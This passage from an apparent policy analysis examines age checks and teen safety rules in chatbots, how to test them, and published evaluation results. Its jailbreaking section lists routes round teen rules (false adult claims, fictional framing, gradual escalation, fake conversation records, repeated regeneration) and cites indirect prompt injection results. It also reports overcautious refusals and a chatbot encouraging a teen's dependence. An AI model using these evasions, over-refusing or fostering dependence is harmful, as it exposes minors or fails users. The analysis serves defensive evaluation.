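An age-conditional policy makes both errors easier to correct. A minor mistaken for an adult is already using a model trained to follow the teen rules, so the service only has to switch them on. An adult mistaken for a minor keeps the same model abilities but loses some topics and features. In ChatGPT, that adult can still use the account for learning and creating, and OpenAI doesn't show it ads. This makes defaulting to the teen rules less disruptive for adults, although it could still frustrate a novelist whose violent role-play is cut off halfway through a chapter.

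When a company removes open-ended chat for minors, a minor misjudged as an adult still has full access to it. She may be worse off than before, because a company that believes minors can no longer chat has less reason to maintain protections for them. So it would make sense for the company to keep testing the adult chatbot with messages from users who seem to be teenagers after the removal. An adult misjudged as a minor loses the chat and may not be willing to send a selfie to get it back.

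An adult mistaken for a minor loses even more when minors are excluded from the whole service. Anthropic restores a disabled account if the user passes an age check by the outside company Yoti, according to its *Age assurance on Claude*, but an adult who relies on Claude for work could lose access until then.

### Age clues within a conversation

Chatbots can often identify a user as a child, yet nothing in the product changes. In Fowler's test, ChatGPT told a tester, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing," but the account remained an adult one. *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) reports that the chatbots it covers could estimate users' ages but took no action when they identified children, contrary to their companies' own policies. The researchers also built a working prototype of an age gate for chatbots, which suggests that the main obstacle isn't technical.

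The case for acting on these clues is strongest when a user states her age. Ignoring "I'm 13" is hard to defend when the model has already used it to write its reply. Ignoring it could also create legal risk in Colorado, where platforms have extra duties if they know or wilfully disregard that a user is a minor. *Willful Disregard Knowledge Standard CPA* (2025), a report from Georgetown Law, examines this standard.

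Many users mention a young age that isn't the account holder's. A father might paste in his daughter's question, a novelist might write in the voice of a 13-year-old, and a child might borrow a parent's account for one evening. Some adults will give a false age to test the rule for fun.

In the worked example, 865,000 accounts are treated as adults. Suppose 20% of the missed minors among them and 0.5% of the adults write something like "I'm 13" in a given month. That would flag 2,000 minors and 4,275 adults. These figures are illustrative too. About 32% of the flagged accounts would belong to minors, well above the 10% threshold for applying teen rules, compared with about 1% of all accounts treated as adults. But if the company closed every flagged account, it would lock out about two adults for each minor.

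The response to a clue that a user is a minor should depend on how much it would inconvenience an adult. The model could immediately apply the teen rules for the rest of the conversation, without accusing the user of lying about their age. A father asking about his daughter's homework would hardly notice. The service could add the clue to its age prediction and move the account to teen settings if more evidence appears. It could ask for a selfie only before allowing something especially risky for a minor, such as sexual role-play.

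An age-conditional policy is best suited to acting on clues about a user's age, because the model can become more cautious at the next message. With a separate teen model, the service has to switch models immediately or give the adult model enough teen training to handle the conversation until the switch. If the service doesn't allow minors to use open-ended chat, acting on a clue could mean closing the chat just after a 14-year-old has written that she wants to hurt herself. The service should provide crisis support before closing it.

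If mentioning school or a birthday leads to stricter rules, some teenagers may stop mentioning them, and the model will then have less information to help them with. Explaining the change would be honest but would also reveal what triggered it. A company can reduce the incentive for teenagers to hide their age by making the teen version useful enough that being moved to it doesn't feel like a punishment.

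### The privacy cost of better checks

Age prediction spares most people from showing ID, but it involves analysing adults' behaviour as well as minors'. Vaishnavi J, a former head of youth policy at Meta who now advises companies on youth safety, points out in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* (2025) that collecting less data protects privacy but can make predictions less accurate. She also notes that ChatGPT lacks the card payments or app-store gates that give some other services evidence of age, so it relies first on prediction. The general topics of someone's chats can reveal much more about them than the age of their account, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and divorces.

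In the worked example, prediction followed by appeals would require selfies from at most 45,000 adults, plus any minors who tried to pass as adults. Checking everyone's ID would involve 1,000,000 people. It would probably find many of the 10,000 minors that prediction missed, but it would also exclude adults who have no suitable document or don't trust the service with one.

Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days of verifying a ChatGPT user, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. Persona keeps Character.AI users' IDs for a week, and Character.AI never sees them, according to PiunikaWeb. Yoti deletes a Claude user's data as soon as it has checked their age, and tells Anthropic only whether they passed. A leak the day after a check should therefore expose less at Yoti than at Persona, which may still hold the user's ID.

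Facial estimation can also run on the user's own phone or computer. The chat platform Discord requires this of any company that provides its facial estimation, according to its *Age Assurance Update FAQ*. Discord also says that more than 90% of its users can continue exactly as before. Vaishnavi J also mentions cryptographic proofs, which could let someone show that a trusted body has confirmed they are over 18 without revealing their name or birth date. Neither method stops an adult from passing the check on a teenager's behalf. A service could ask for a new check when an account's behaviour changes sharply, but to notice the change it would have to keep monitoring people who have already proved their age.

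## Measuring whether teen rules are followed

A chatbot may break the teen rules even when an age check has correctly identified the user as a teenager. A sound test of whether it follows the rules compares its replies to teenagers and adults who make the same requests. Counting bad replies on teen accounts alone can mislead, because a chatbot that refused to discuss love with anyone would score well even if it ignored the user's age.

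### The paired test

The tester first collects requests that the adult policy allows and the teen policy restricts, such as "Pretend to be my boyfriend" or a request for a very strict diet plan. She sends each request twice, in separate new conversations that differ only in whether the minor condition is on. She then scores the reply to the supposed teenager under the teen policy and the reply to the supposed adult under the adult policy, which gives four possible outcomes.

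| Minor condition | The reply follows the policy | The reply doesn't follow it |
|---|---|---|
| On | Teen protected: the chatbot withholds the restricted material | Teen exposed: the chatbot provides it |
| Off | Adult served: the chatbot does what the user asked | Adult wrongly refused: the chatbot withholds something adults may have |

Suppose three chatbots each receive 200 such requests under both conditions (the numbers are invented).

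| Chatbot | Teen protected | Teen exposed | Adult served | Adult wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 20 | 184 | 16 |
| B | 180 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| C | 70 | 130 | 130 | 70 |

On teen accounts alone, A and B look equally good. But B also turns most adults away, so its teen rules add little to its general caution. A simple measure captures the difference:

effect of the minor condition = share of requests withheld with it on − share withheld with it off

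The effect is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82 for A and 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for B. It is zero for C, which ignores the user's age. A school with no adult users might be happy with B. A company that serves everyone would probably face pressure to loosen B, leaving its teenage users with little protection.

The test also needs requests that both policies allow, such as questions about algebra, periods or contraception. Without them, a chatbot that refused everything a teenager asked would get a perfect score for protection. The table leaves out wrongful refusals, such as refusing a 15-year-old's question about contraception, so the tester should count them separately.

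The wording of the test requests must not reveal the user's age. If a request mentions a Year 9 teacher, the model may treat the user as a child even with the condition off, and the test will underestimate the condition's effect. An outside tester who can't switch the condition directly can compare a teen account with an adult account on the same subscription plan, on the same day. She should turn off the chatbot's memory of past chats, or one request may influence the reply to the next.

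Scoring can introduce errors of its own. A grader who knows that the user is 14 may judge the same words more harshly. It is safer to have graders record what each reply contains without knowing the condition, and to apply the teen or adult policy afterwards. Two people should grade a sample independently, and simple agreement between them can look better than it is. If each grader calls 90% of replies safe and they agree on 90% of all replies, they may still agree on only half of the replies that each one flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

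κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A value this low suggests that the policy needs clearer wording.

Small tests can miss real failures. If a chatbot breaks a teen rule in 10% of 200 test requests, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Even if it never fails in 300 requests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 requests for each version of the chatbot. Repeating requests is worthwhile because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, but ten replies to one request are less informative than one reply to each of ten requests.

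### Adapting the test to the other designs

For a teen-tuned model, the tester sends each request to both the teen model and the adult model. The four possible outcomes are the same, but the result reflects every difference between the models, including differences in general ability. To isolate the effect of the teen tuning, the company can also test the teen model as it was before that tuning.

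The company should run these tests with its classifiers off and then on. Suppose the teen model exposes the user in 60 of 200 requests with the classifiers off and in 10 with them on. The classifiers then prevent most of these exposures, so changing their thresholds could matter more than retraining the model. The company still needs to run tests from real teen accounts to catch routing errors.

A structured product such as Character.AI's Stories needs a different approach because a teenager can't type most of the requests. Testers can instead pursue the same goals in each product, such as getting a character to act as a jealous boyfriend or finding comfort after a row with a parent. They could spend 20 minutes on each goal in a teen account, and then in an adult account with open-ended chat. If no tester reaches the boyfriend scene in the teen account, that is evidence of protection. The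 test would also show a drawback of the design if no tester finds comfort there.

Testers can't read every route through Stories, so they must sample them. Choosing options at random gives an estimate of what a typical user sees, while always choosing the option closest to a forbidden subject gives a better idea of the worst case. Testers should report failures per hour of use, since one scene in a story may contain as much text as several chat replies.

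### OpenAI's U18 scores

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI published its first dedicated test results for under-18s, covering the new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The test examples come from difficult real conversations, and some are adversarial. OpenAI runs these tests without system-level safeguards, so the scores mainly describe the model's own behaviour. The scores below are not_unsafe scores, where 1 means that no reply broke the teen policy.

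| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change from June to Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.808 | +0.173 | 0.810 |
| Age-restricted goods, services and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.865 | +0.140 | 0.857 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.872 | +0.040 | 0.867 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.987 | +0.010 | 0.977 |
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.971 | +0.009 | 0.984 |
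| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.921 | −0.016 | 0.927 |

Sol improved most on eating disorders, but this was still its weakest category, with violations of the policy in about 19% of the examples. Sol did worse than the June model only on emotional reliance, where the failure rate rose from 6.3% to 7.9%, an increase of about a quarter. This category is also the closest to Character.AI's worry that teenagers could come to depend on a chatbot even if each of its replies is acceptable.

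It is unclear how much of this change is real. OpenAI claims gains on age-restricted goods and sexual content, but it also reports "no statistically significant differences" from the GPT-5.5 models. The lack of significance is surprising for eating disorders, because a rise from 0.635 to 0.808 would be significant in a standard comparison unless each model answered fewer than about 50 independent examples.

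Other scores suggest a much larger test. The original GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.637 on eating disorders, only 0.002 more than the June update. If both models answered the same set of examples once each, a difference that small would require more than 300 examples. Perhaps OpenAI ran a small set many times, or its statement about significance is too broad. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the number of examples and the margins of error. The improvement on eating disorders and age-restricted goods seems likely, since both new models scored well above every GPT-5.5 version in OpenAI's table. The small changes in the other categories could easily be noise.

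Improvement on hard cases can also look larger than it is. OpenAI builds its general content tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If it chose the U18 examples the same way, a new model could score higher partly because it fails on different cases, which the test doesn't include.

#### Why these scores aren't failure rates

OpenAI warns against reading the U18 scores as estimates of how often failures happen in normal use. The overall failure rate depends on how common the hard cases are:

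overall rate = (share of hard cases × failure rate on them) + (share of other cases × failure rate on them)

If 1 in 10,000 messages from teenagers resembled the eating disorder examples, and Sol never failed on the rest, its 19% failure rate on these hard cases would mean about 19 bad replies per million messages. If 1 in 100 did, it would mean about 1,900. OpenAI hasn't published the actual share of messages that are this hard, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with real figures.

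The scores don't compare the three designs either. They cover only the top row of the paired test, because OpenAI didn't report how the models answered the same requests from adults. A model could also raise its score by refusing more of teenagers' harmless questions, and the U18 results wouldn't show it. Character.AI has given no comparable scores for its teen model, and the two companies would probably have used different examples and policies anyway.

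#### Later models

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six U18 categories, with the largest gains again in eating disorders and age-restricted goods and challenges. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model released on September 22, also beat its GPT-5.6 counterpart in all six. GPT-6 Luna improved in five and did slightly worse on self-harm, though the decline wasn't statistically significant.

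Improvement across three new models is better evidence of progress than one good result, but all three results come from OpenAI's tests. Comparing the September scores with the August ones is also risky. OpenAI ran the September tests with its teen protections on, but didn't specify in its August description whether they were on. It also cautions that scores from different system cards aren't generally comparable because its graders and examples change. A fair comparison uses scores for old and new models from the same card.

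The models have changed again since then. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an October update to GPT-6 Sol and Luna, another update to Luna dated October 29, and a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. A school should ask which version its students get and look for that version's U18 results, because a good score for Astra is weak evidence that a smaller model on a free account follows the teen rules.

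### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's tests use its own policy and exclude most of the product around the model. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested the whole product on teen accounts. After letting OpenAI check a draft for factual errors, the Institute described ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. This is stronger evidence that the product uses an age-conditional policy than OpenAI's own wording is.

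The testers sent the same prompts to teen accounts before and after OpenAI launched the teen version, from July 13 to August 17 and from August 25 to September 28. The mental-health set contained 390 prompts. Before seeing any replies, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided that 201 of them warranted a crisis resource, which made it harder for the results to influence the standard. On accounts with a stated age of 13, ChatGPT answered these 201 prompts as follows.

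| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of the listed resources (hotline, professional or general medical help) | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

With 201 prompts, the three-point fall in replies giving any resource could easily be chance. The ten-point fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be due to chance. It was concentrated in certain subjects, and the average obscures large changes in both directions. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use.

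These results are compatible with OpenAI's high score for self-harm because the two tests measure different things. OpenAI counted replies that broke its policy, while the Institute checked whether replies offered particular kinds of help. For prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. A kind and accurate reply that names no hotline would fail the Institute's check but might not break OpenAI's policy. The Institute's clinical reviewers judged much of the advice sound. For example, ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie target and urged her to tell her mother about her symptoms.

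A chatbot can make too many referrals. The psychiatrists thought none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one for 27 of them. A teenager who gets a crisis number when she asks about losing her homework may ignore it when she needs it.

#### Did the teen version cause the changes?

The Institute calls the launch a natural experiment but acknowledges that changes to the underlying model could explain the results. OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's models on August 6, during the first period, and released Astra and the smaller GPT-6 models during the second. Any of these changes could have affected hotline referrals. The testers also left ChatGPT's memory on, which is the default, and ran 990 prompts on one account over several weeks. This is realistic for a heavy user, but a teenager's first message about depression might get a different reply.

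Sending the 201 prompts from adult accounts in both periods would have separated most of the effect of the teen version from the effect of new models:

effect of the teen version = (teen after − teen before) − (adult after − adult before)

If hotline referrals had also fallen by ten points for adults, the new models would be the likely cause, whereas if they had stayed the same, the teen version would be the most likely cause. The Institute had accounts with a stated age of 19, but it used them to check whether ChatGPT would detect a child.

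#### Failures that a simple score would miss

ChatGPT refused every prompt that openly asked for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. But when a tester wrote "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as the tester's partner. ChatGPT would have earned a perfect score on a test made up only of obvious requests, so the paired test should also include ordinary lines that become romantic only because of the role the chatbot takes.

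In another exchange, ChatGPT wrote that it wouldn't role-play someone threatening to harm herself with a gun, and then continued the scene in the next sentence. An automated grader that looked for a refusal at the start would have counted this as a success, so graders have to read the whole reply.

A feature can also work as designed without achieving its purpose. The new homework reminder appeared in 91% of the relevant tests, yet ChatGPT went on to complete all 80 assignments, compared with about 80% of them before the launch. The feature would look successful if evaluators measured only how often the reminder appeared, and not how often the student ended up with the answers.

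ChatGPT also did poorly at following the rule against implying feelings. The testers ran 168 prompts about relationships and development on accounts with stated ages of 13 and 17. Most replies were functionally the same before and after the launch. When asked about its favourite colour, ChatGPT chose deep blue. When a user said her friends were worried about how much she talked to it, it told her she didn't have to stop. The first reply is probably harmless on its own, but the second encourages the kind of dependence that OpenAI's rules are meant to prevent. A good test would weight such cases by severity.

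The Institute found no meaningful difference in how ChatGPT treated 13-year-olds and 17-year-olds, as one would expect from a single policy for both.

#### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI disputes the Institute's results. It told Engadget (*Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*) that most of the testing may have taken place before parental controls had finished activating. The objection is strongest for parental alerts. The testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI says alerts can begin only about three hours after linking. Only some of the accounts had been linked for longer than that, so the test probably overstates the problem. It could easily be repeated with accounts linked the day before.

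A delay in activating parental controls doesn't explain the replies about hotlines or the chatbot's favourite colour. The Institute also confirmed that its accounts were in the teen version before it ran the second set of tests. Stronger reasons for caution are that the Institute didn't measure agreement between graders and that it tested only in English in the United States, from accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area.

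The Institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s. The rating depends on how severe and how likely each harm is, so a chatbot can receive it for missing too many crises, even if most of its replies are safe and it handles other subjects well. According to Engadget, the OpenAI Foundation partly funds the Institute. That gives readers a reason to check for leniency, though this rating was not lenient.

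### Earlier tests with teen accounts

Outside groups had posed as teenagers to test chatbots before, mostly to show that serious failures were possible. In April 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers published tests of Character.AI, Replika and Nomi, which easily produced sexual content and dangerous advice, as Duffy (2025) reported in *Kids and teens under 18 shouldn’t use AI companion apps*. Of the three, only Character.AI allowed teenagers and had rules for them. Bad replies from Replika and Nomi showed what a minor could see after getting past the age limit, but those apps had no teen rules to break.

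Character.AI had refused to complete a disclosure form before that test, saying the form asked for a large amount of proprietary information. The researchers therefore had to judge the product from its replies. They could find failures this way but could not tell whether the teen model, the classifiers or user-written characters caused them.

The same problem of mixed designs affects Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The testers used teen accounts and protections "where available". Claude's app doesn't admit minors, so the Claude results can't measure teen rules as the ChatGPT results can. The assessment found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm but still missed warning signs of conditions such as anxiety, mania and psychosis. This is a reason for testers to include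 indirect hints of distress as well as open statements.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, instead measured how long ChatGPT took to produce harmful material. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds on three accounts and got a suicide plan within 65 minutes, according to CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. One such result disproves a claim that the chatbot never does this. But the time depends heavily on what the researchers typed and how persistent they were, so it is weak evidence of how often real teenagers would get the same reply.

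CCDH then repeated its queries on a larger scale and judged more than half of 1,200 replies dangerous, according to TRT Global's *ChatGPT antaa nuorille vaarallisia neuvoja huumeista, alkoholista ja itsemurhasta*. This figure shows how ChatGPT handled those queries in 2025, but it isn't a general failure rate for teen accounts because the researchers chose the queries to probe for harm. The test also predates OpenAI's U18 principles, so judging the current rules fairly would require running the queries again.

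### What a child-safety benchmark would need

A benchmark is a fixed set of requests with a scoring method. Common Sense Media's testers supplement their own prompts with industry benchmarks, according to its *Risk Assessments*. Researchers can use a benchmark to run the same test on several companies' models, which they can't do with OpenAI's U18 examples because those are private.

Most benchmarks are easiest to run through an API, which limits what they can show about teen products. The version of ChatGPT that minors get isn't available through the API. A researcher can add an instruction that the user is 14, but the result would describe an app that another company might build, without ChatGPT's account settings and filters. If the researcher doesn't mention age, the benchmark measures how the model treats a user of unknown age, which still gives some idea of what a minor would see if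 ChatGPT failed to identify them as one.

A test set for teen rules should specify how a model should respond to each request from a teenager and from an adult, and some requests should also distinguish a 13-year-old from a 17-year-old. The set should include harmless questions on sensitive subjects such as puberty, because otherwise the most restrictive model will score highest even if it refuses to answer them.

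If every request were published, developers could train their models on them, and scores could rise without any improvement on new requests. The benchmark's creators can check for this by keeping half of the requests private and comparing results on the two halves. If a model breaks the teen rules in 2% of the published cases and 12% of the private ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published half, and the 12% figure is more reliable.

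A school can apply the same idea on a small scale. It could write 100 requests based on what its students ask, half of them harmless, and have two staff members agree on the right response to each before they see any replies. With so few requests, the test can't measure rare failures, but it can reveal large differences between products and sudden changes after an update. The staff should keep the list private and save every reply so they can check later whether the product or their own judgment has changed.

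## How each design stands up to jailbreaking

Testing a chatbot with plainly worded requests shows how it treats students who accept its first answer. Some teenagers will reword the request, argue, or look for a way round the rule, while others will break it without meaning to. *SproutBench* (2025), a set of test prompts for models that young people use, covers attempts to get round restrictions "intentionally or unintentionally". A 14-year-old who wants the next chapter of a love story may not know that a rule exists, but her request poses much the same problem for the model as a deliberate attempt to break it.

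These attempts can target four parts of the system.

| Target | What the user does |
|---|---|
| The age condition | Claims to be an adult, or writes like one |
| The content rules | Presents the request as fiction, or approaches it in small steps |
| The conversation record | Alters or invents earlier messages so that the chatbot seems to have agreed already |
| The service | Moves to an adult's account or another company's chatbot |

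Changing accounts is often the easiest way around the restrictions, and a company that blocks the other three ways may push teenagers towards it. It isn't strictly jailbreaking, because it doesn't involve getting a model to break its rules.

### Claiming to be an adult

A teen-tuned model has no adult mode for a user to switch on, but claiming to be an adult could still have some effect. If the developer tuned a copy of a finished chatbot for adults, that chatbot may have learned to answer more frankly when people mention a spouse or a mortgage, and the teen tuning may not have fully removed that tendency.

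A model with age-specific rules receives information about a user's age from both the account and the user, and has to follow the account. The wording of the system message probably matters. If it gives the user's age as 15, the user can contradict it, and developers generally train models to take account of what people say about themselves. If it instructs the model to apply the under-18 rules, as OpenAI's can, a user's claim to be 19 doesn't change the instruction.

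The best published evidence that a shared model would keep to such an instruction is GPT-6 Astra's 99.99% score for resisting users who try to override system or developer instructions. OpenAI generates these attacks with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. A false age may work differently from these attacks, because the user supplies misleading information without asking the model to ignore anything. On a large service, even a 0.01% failure rate would let through about 100 of every million attempts by teenagers.

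The safest approach is to let what users say about their age tighten the rules but never loosen them. When someone on a teen account writes that he is 25, the model can point him to the age check and keep the teen rules until he passes. This inconveniences adults the service has mistaken for teens, but they can use the check to correct the error. A teenager who gives her real age and then says she was joking shouldn't get the adult rules back in the same conversation.

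Developers can train a model to resist false claims of adulthood by using examples in which a request includes such a claim and the teen reply still scores best. They can also measure how much the claim weakens the restrictions. In the invented paired test, chatbot A withheld restricted material in 180 of 200 requests with the minor condition on and in 16 with it off, so the condition produced 164 refusals. If adding a claim to be 21 lowered the 180 to 150, it would undo 30 of those refusals, or about 18%. A company with a teen-tuned model can make the same comparison between its teen and adult models.

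When a company has removed open-ended chat, the teenager has no chatbot to persuade. She can only try to convince the age check.

### Fictional framing and gradual escalation

A separate teen model gives less protection when a user disguises a request. Like a shared model, it has to detect when a scene between two invented characters has become a romance between the chatbot and the user. Even if it is very strict about obvious requests, it may miss disguised ones.

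Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, found signs of this problem when they told six models that the user was a teenager. They compared 43 requests with an obvious link to substance use or sexual content with 75 ordinary requests for films and television series. Qwen3.5-27B gave no unsuitable answers to the first group, but 80% of its answers to the second were, often because it recommended titles with adult ratings. The gap was 54 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, 48.4 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.7 for Gemini 3 Flash.

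The researchers then changed one phrase in each film request, so that a teenager asked for an "explicit" or "naughty" film instead of a good one. The share of unsuitable answers fell by up to 57.3 points in five of the six models, mostly because they started to refuse, but rose by 57.3 to 60 points in Gemini 3 Flash. A model that took the user's age into account would have avoided unsuitable answers to both versions.

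In some of the open models, Misra and colleagues also swapped the internal representation of the changed word between the two versions of a request. The swap changed how often the answers were unsuitable, but only when made in the early layers, which other research associates with the meaning of individual words. These models may therefore be reacting partly to warning words, and a fictional framing that leaves those words out could get past them.

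Nobody was trying to trick the models in this test, so it didn't measure resistance to jailbreaking, and recommending an adult-rated film to a 17-year-old is a fairly minor failure. Asking for an explicit film also changes the request, so some of the extra refusals may have been sensible. The main judge was Qwen3.5-27B, one of the models under test, although three AI judges agreed on 85.3% of a sample of its answers. The models received a single added line about the user's age, so the results are more relevant to a small company's app than to ChatGPT for Teens.

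A user can also approach a forbidden subject gradually, so that no single message looks alarming. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested this with an AI model playing a child aged 7 to 11. In each of 100 scenarios, the simulated child asked five questions with a goal in mind, such as using innocent follow-ups to get an explanation unsuitable for her age. Another AI model scored the replies from 1 to 5. The scores fell over the five turns. Stating the child's age raised them but didn't significantly slow the decline.

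The stronger models were fairly stable, while some weaker ones declined steadily. The decline came mainly from generic refusals and a loss of emotional support, and Arif and colleagues found no general increase in harmful content. Under this kind of pressure, the models were more likely to become unhelpful than to give in, but an unhelpful reply would still fail a child asking about a frightening experience. Five questions from a simulated 9-year-old are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a 16-year-old who spends all evening trying to jailbreak it.

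Younger users may be at more risk even when they aren't trying to break a rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) covers 1,200 multi-turn conversations with simulated children, who write simply and trust the chatbot. Every model in the study was less safe with younger simulated users. A developer who trains a teen model only against clever attackers could miss this risk.

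Removing open-ended chat gives users fewer places to disguise a forbidden request. In a menu-based feature like Character.AI's Stories, the premise may be the only such place, and the service can remove any later option that would bring the story closer to a forbidden scene.

### Altering the conversation record

Character.AI's ban on teenagers editing replies protected the conversation record, which can sway a teen-tuned model as well as a shared one.

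The most reliable defence against altered replies is for the service to keep its own copy of every reply and ignore any changed version. This works equally well with a separate teen model or a shared one. But the user can still paste an invented conversation into an ordinary message. OpenAI trains its models to give quoted text no authority, so a shared model should not treat the pasted conversation as evidence that it has already agreed to a role. A separate teen model needs the same training.

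If minors can't chat, they have no replies to edit, and in a menu-based story the service itself wrote every option they chose.

### Leaving the protected account

None of these designs protects a teenager who is using an adult's account on the same service. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) reports that children thought it was possible to get round social media age checks based on birth dates or selfies. Some had already lied about their age when platforms required users under 13 to have a parent's permission. A 14-year-old boy described a service that asked his age and then whether he was sure. But a 13-year-old girl hadn't challenged the check because she thought she wouldn't look old enough and that the rules were there for a reason, so even an imperfect check may deter some children.

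Once a minor has an adult account, the adult product's rules matter most. korabench, a newsletter from a child-safety benchmark project, describes tests in which an AI model played a child in popular apps. A Character.AI chatbot promised a lonely "10-year-old" that their bond would be secret and that it would never leave. The company doesn't admit 10-year-olds, so the exchange shows what a child could encounter after getting past the age limit. A critic of Character.AI's decision to remove open-ended chat for minors told Fortune that the change left in place the design features that encourage emotional dependence, for adults as well as children.

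A shared model can at least switch to the teen rules if a teenager mentions her age. If she moves to another company's chatbot, only that company's protections apply.

### Why repeated attempts matter

A teenager can try again after every refusal, often by pressing a button to regenerate the reply. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

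1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). To keep that chance below 5%, the model would have to fail no more than about once in 1,000 attempts.

Attempts are rarely independent, though, so the true chance of success can be higher or lower. Suppose 1% of requests always work and the rest never do. A teenager who repeats one request 50 times has only a 1% chance of success, because every repeat gets the same result. If she tries 50 unrelated requests, the chance returns to about 40%.

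People also learn from refusals. If a student's chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with each attempt, her chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts is about 83%. She can then reuse the wording that worked or share it with friends, so one persistent student can give a whole class a working jailbreak, even if nobody else would have spent more than a minute trying.

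Jailbreak attempts in the same conversation also affect one another, because the model's earlier replies influence its later ones. A model that has firmly refused may be more likely to refuse again, and one that has partly complied may be easier to push further. A tester should therefore run some attempts in fresh chats and others in a single long chat.

The designs differ in how many jailbreak attempts they allow. A user of a teen-tuned or shared model can make an attempt with every message. A menu-based story may accept only one free-text premise, but a teenager could start 50 stories in an afternoon. The service can reduce this risk by imposing a delay after an account submits a set number of rejected premises.

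Repeated attempts also make tests harder to score. In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak tests, a model passes an n-attempt test only if it avoids giving unsafe help in every attempt. OpenAI notes that the grader must also be reliable across all the attempts. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of safe replies, even a perfect model would fail about 40% of 50-attempt tests. OpenAI therefore expects results to vary more when attackers get more attempts.

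### OpenAI's jailbreak results

OpenAI also tests its models with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, most of which worked against earlier models. The scores below are the share of these prompts for which the model refused to give unsafe help.

| Risk | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 73.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 73.0% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
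| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 77.0% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 87.5% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison favours the newer models. The attacker models that wrote the prompts were told to break GPT models, and OpenAI designed the prompt set to defeat earlier versions, so GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores don't show how it performs in ordinary use. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data, so Astra is less likely to have just learned one attacker's style. But an attacker that wrote new prompts to break Astra might do better.

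The smaller GPT-6 models were less resistant in most categories, which matters if students on free accounts don't get Astra. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse even legitimate requests, so a school should test harmless questions under the same pressure.

OpenAI tests its models against multi-turn attackers that adapt to the model's answers. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna performed about as well as recent predecessors, though OpenAI called the results "directional rather than definitive". In September, Astra did better than earlier models against attackers that differed from those in its training. OpenAI presents the multi-turn scores in a chart rather than a table, and it tested the model without its production classifiers.

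Neither set of results measures how well the teen rules resist jailbreaks. The fixed prompts cover biology, violence and cybersecurity, where the model should refuse to give dangerous help to adults too. Training a model to refuse weapons requests reliably may not make it equally reliable at applying limits that depend on the user's age.

*Safe-Child-LLM* (2025) has a similar limitation, even though it concerns children. Its 200 adversarial prompts cover ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and people labelled whether each jailbreak succeeded. It found serious weaknesses in leading models, but its prompts came from general collections of attacks, so many probably test rules that also protect adults.

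OpenAI's U18 tests are closer to what a school needs, because they apply the teen policy and include some adversarial examples. But OpenAI gives each category a single score that combines plain and adversarial examples, and it doesn't list emotional reliance as a subject of the adversarial ones. It could make the results much more useful by publishing separate scores, along with how often a model failed after 1, 10 and 50 attempts.

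Any published score should include the number of attempts, as Astra's results on a different kind of attack show. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, measured indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate against Astra would be only about 0.6% per attempt, so a single-attempt score would have made the risk look much smaller.

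### What classifiers add

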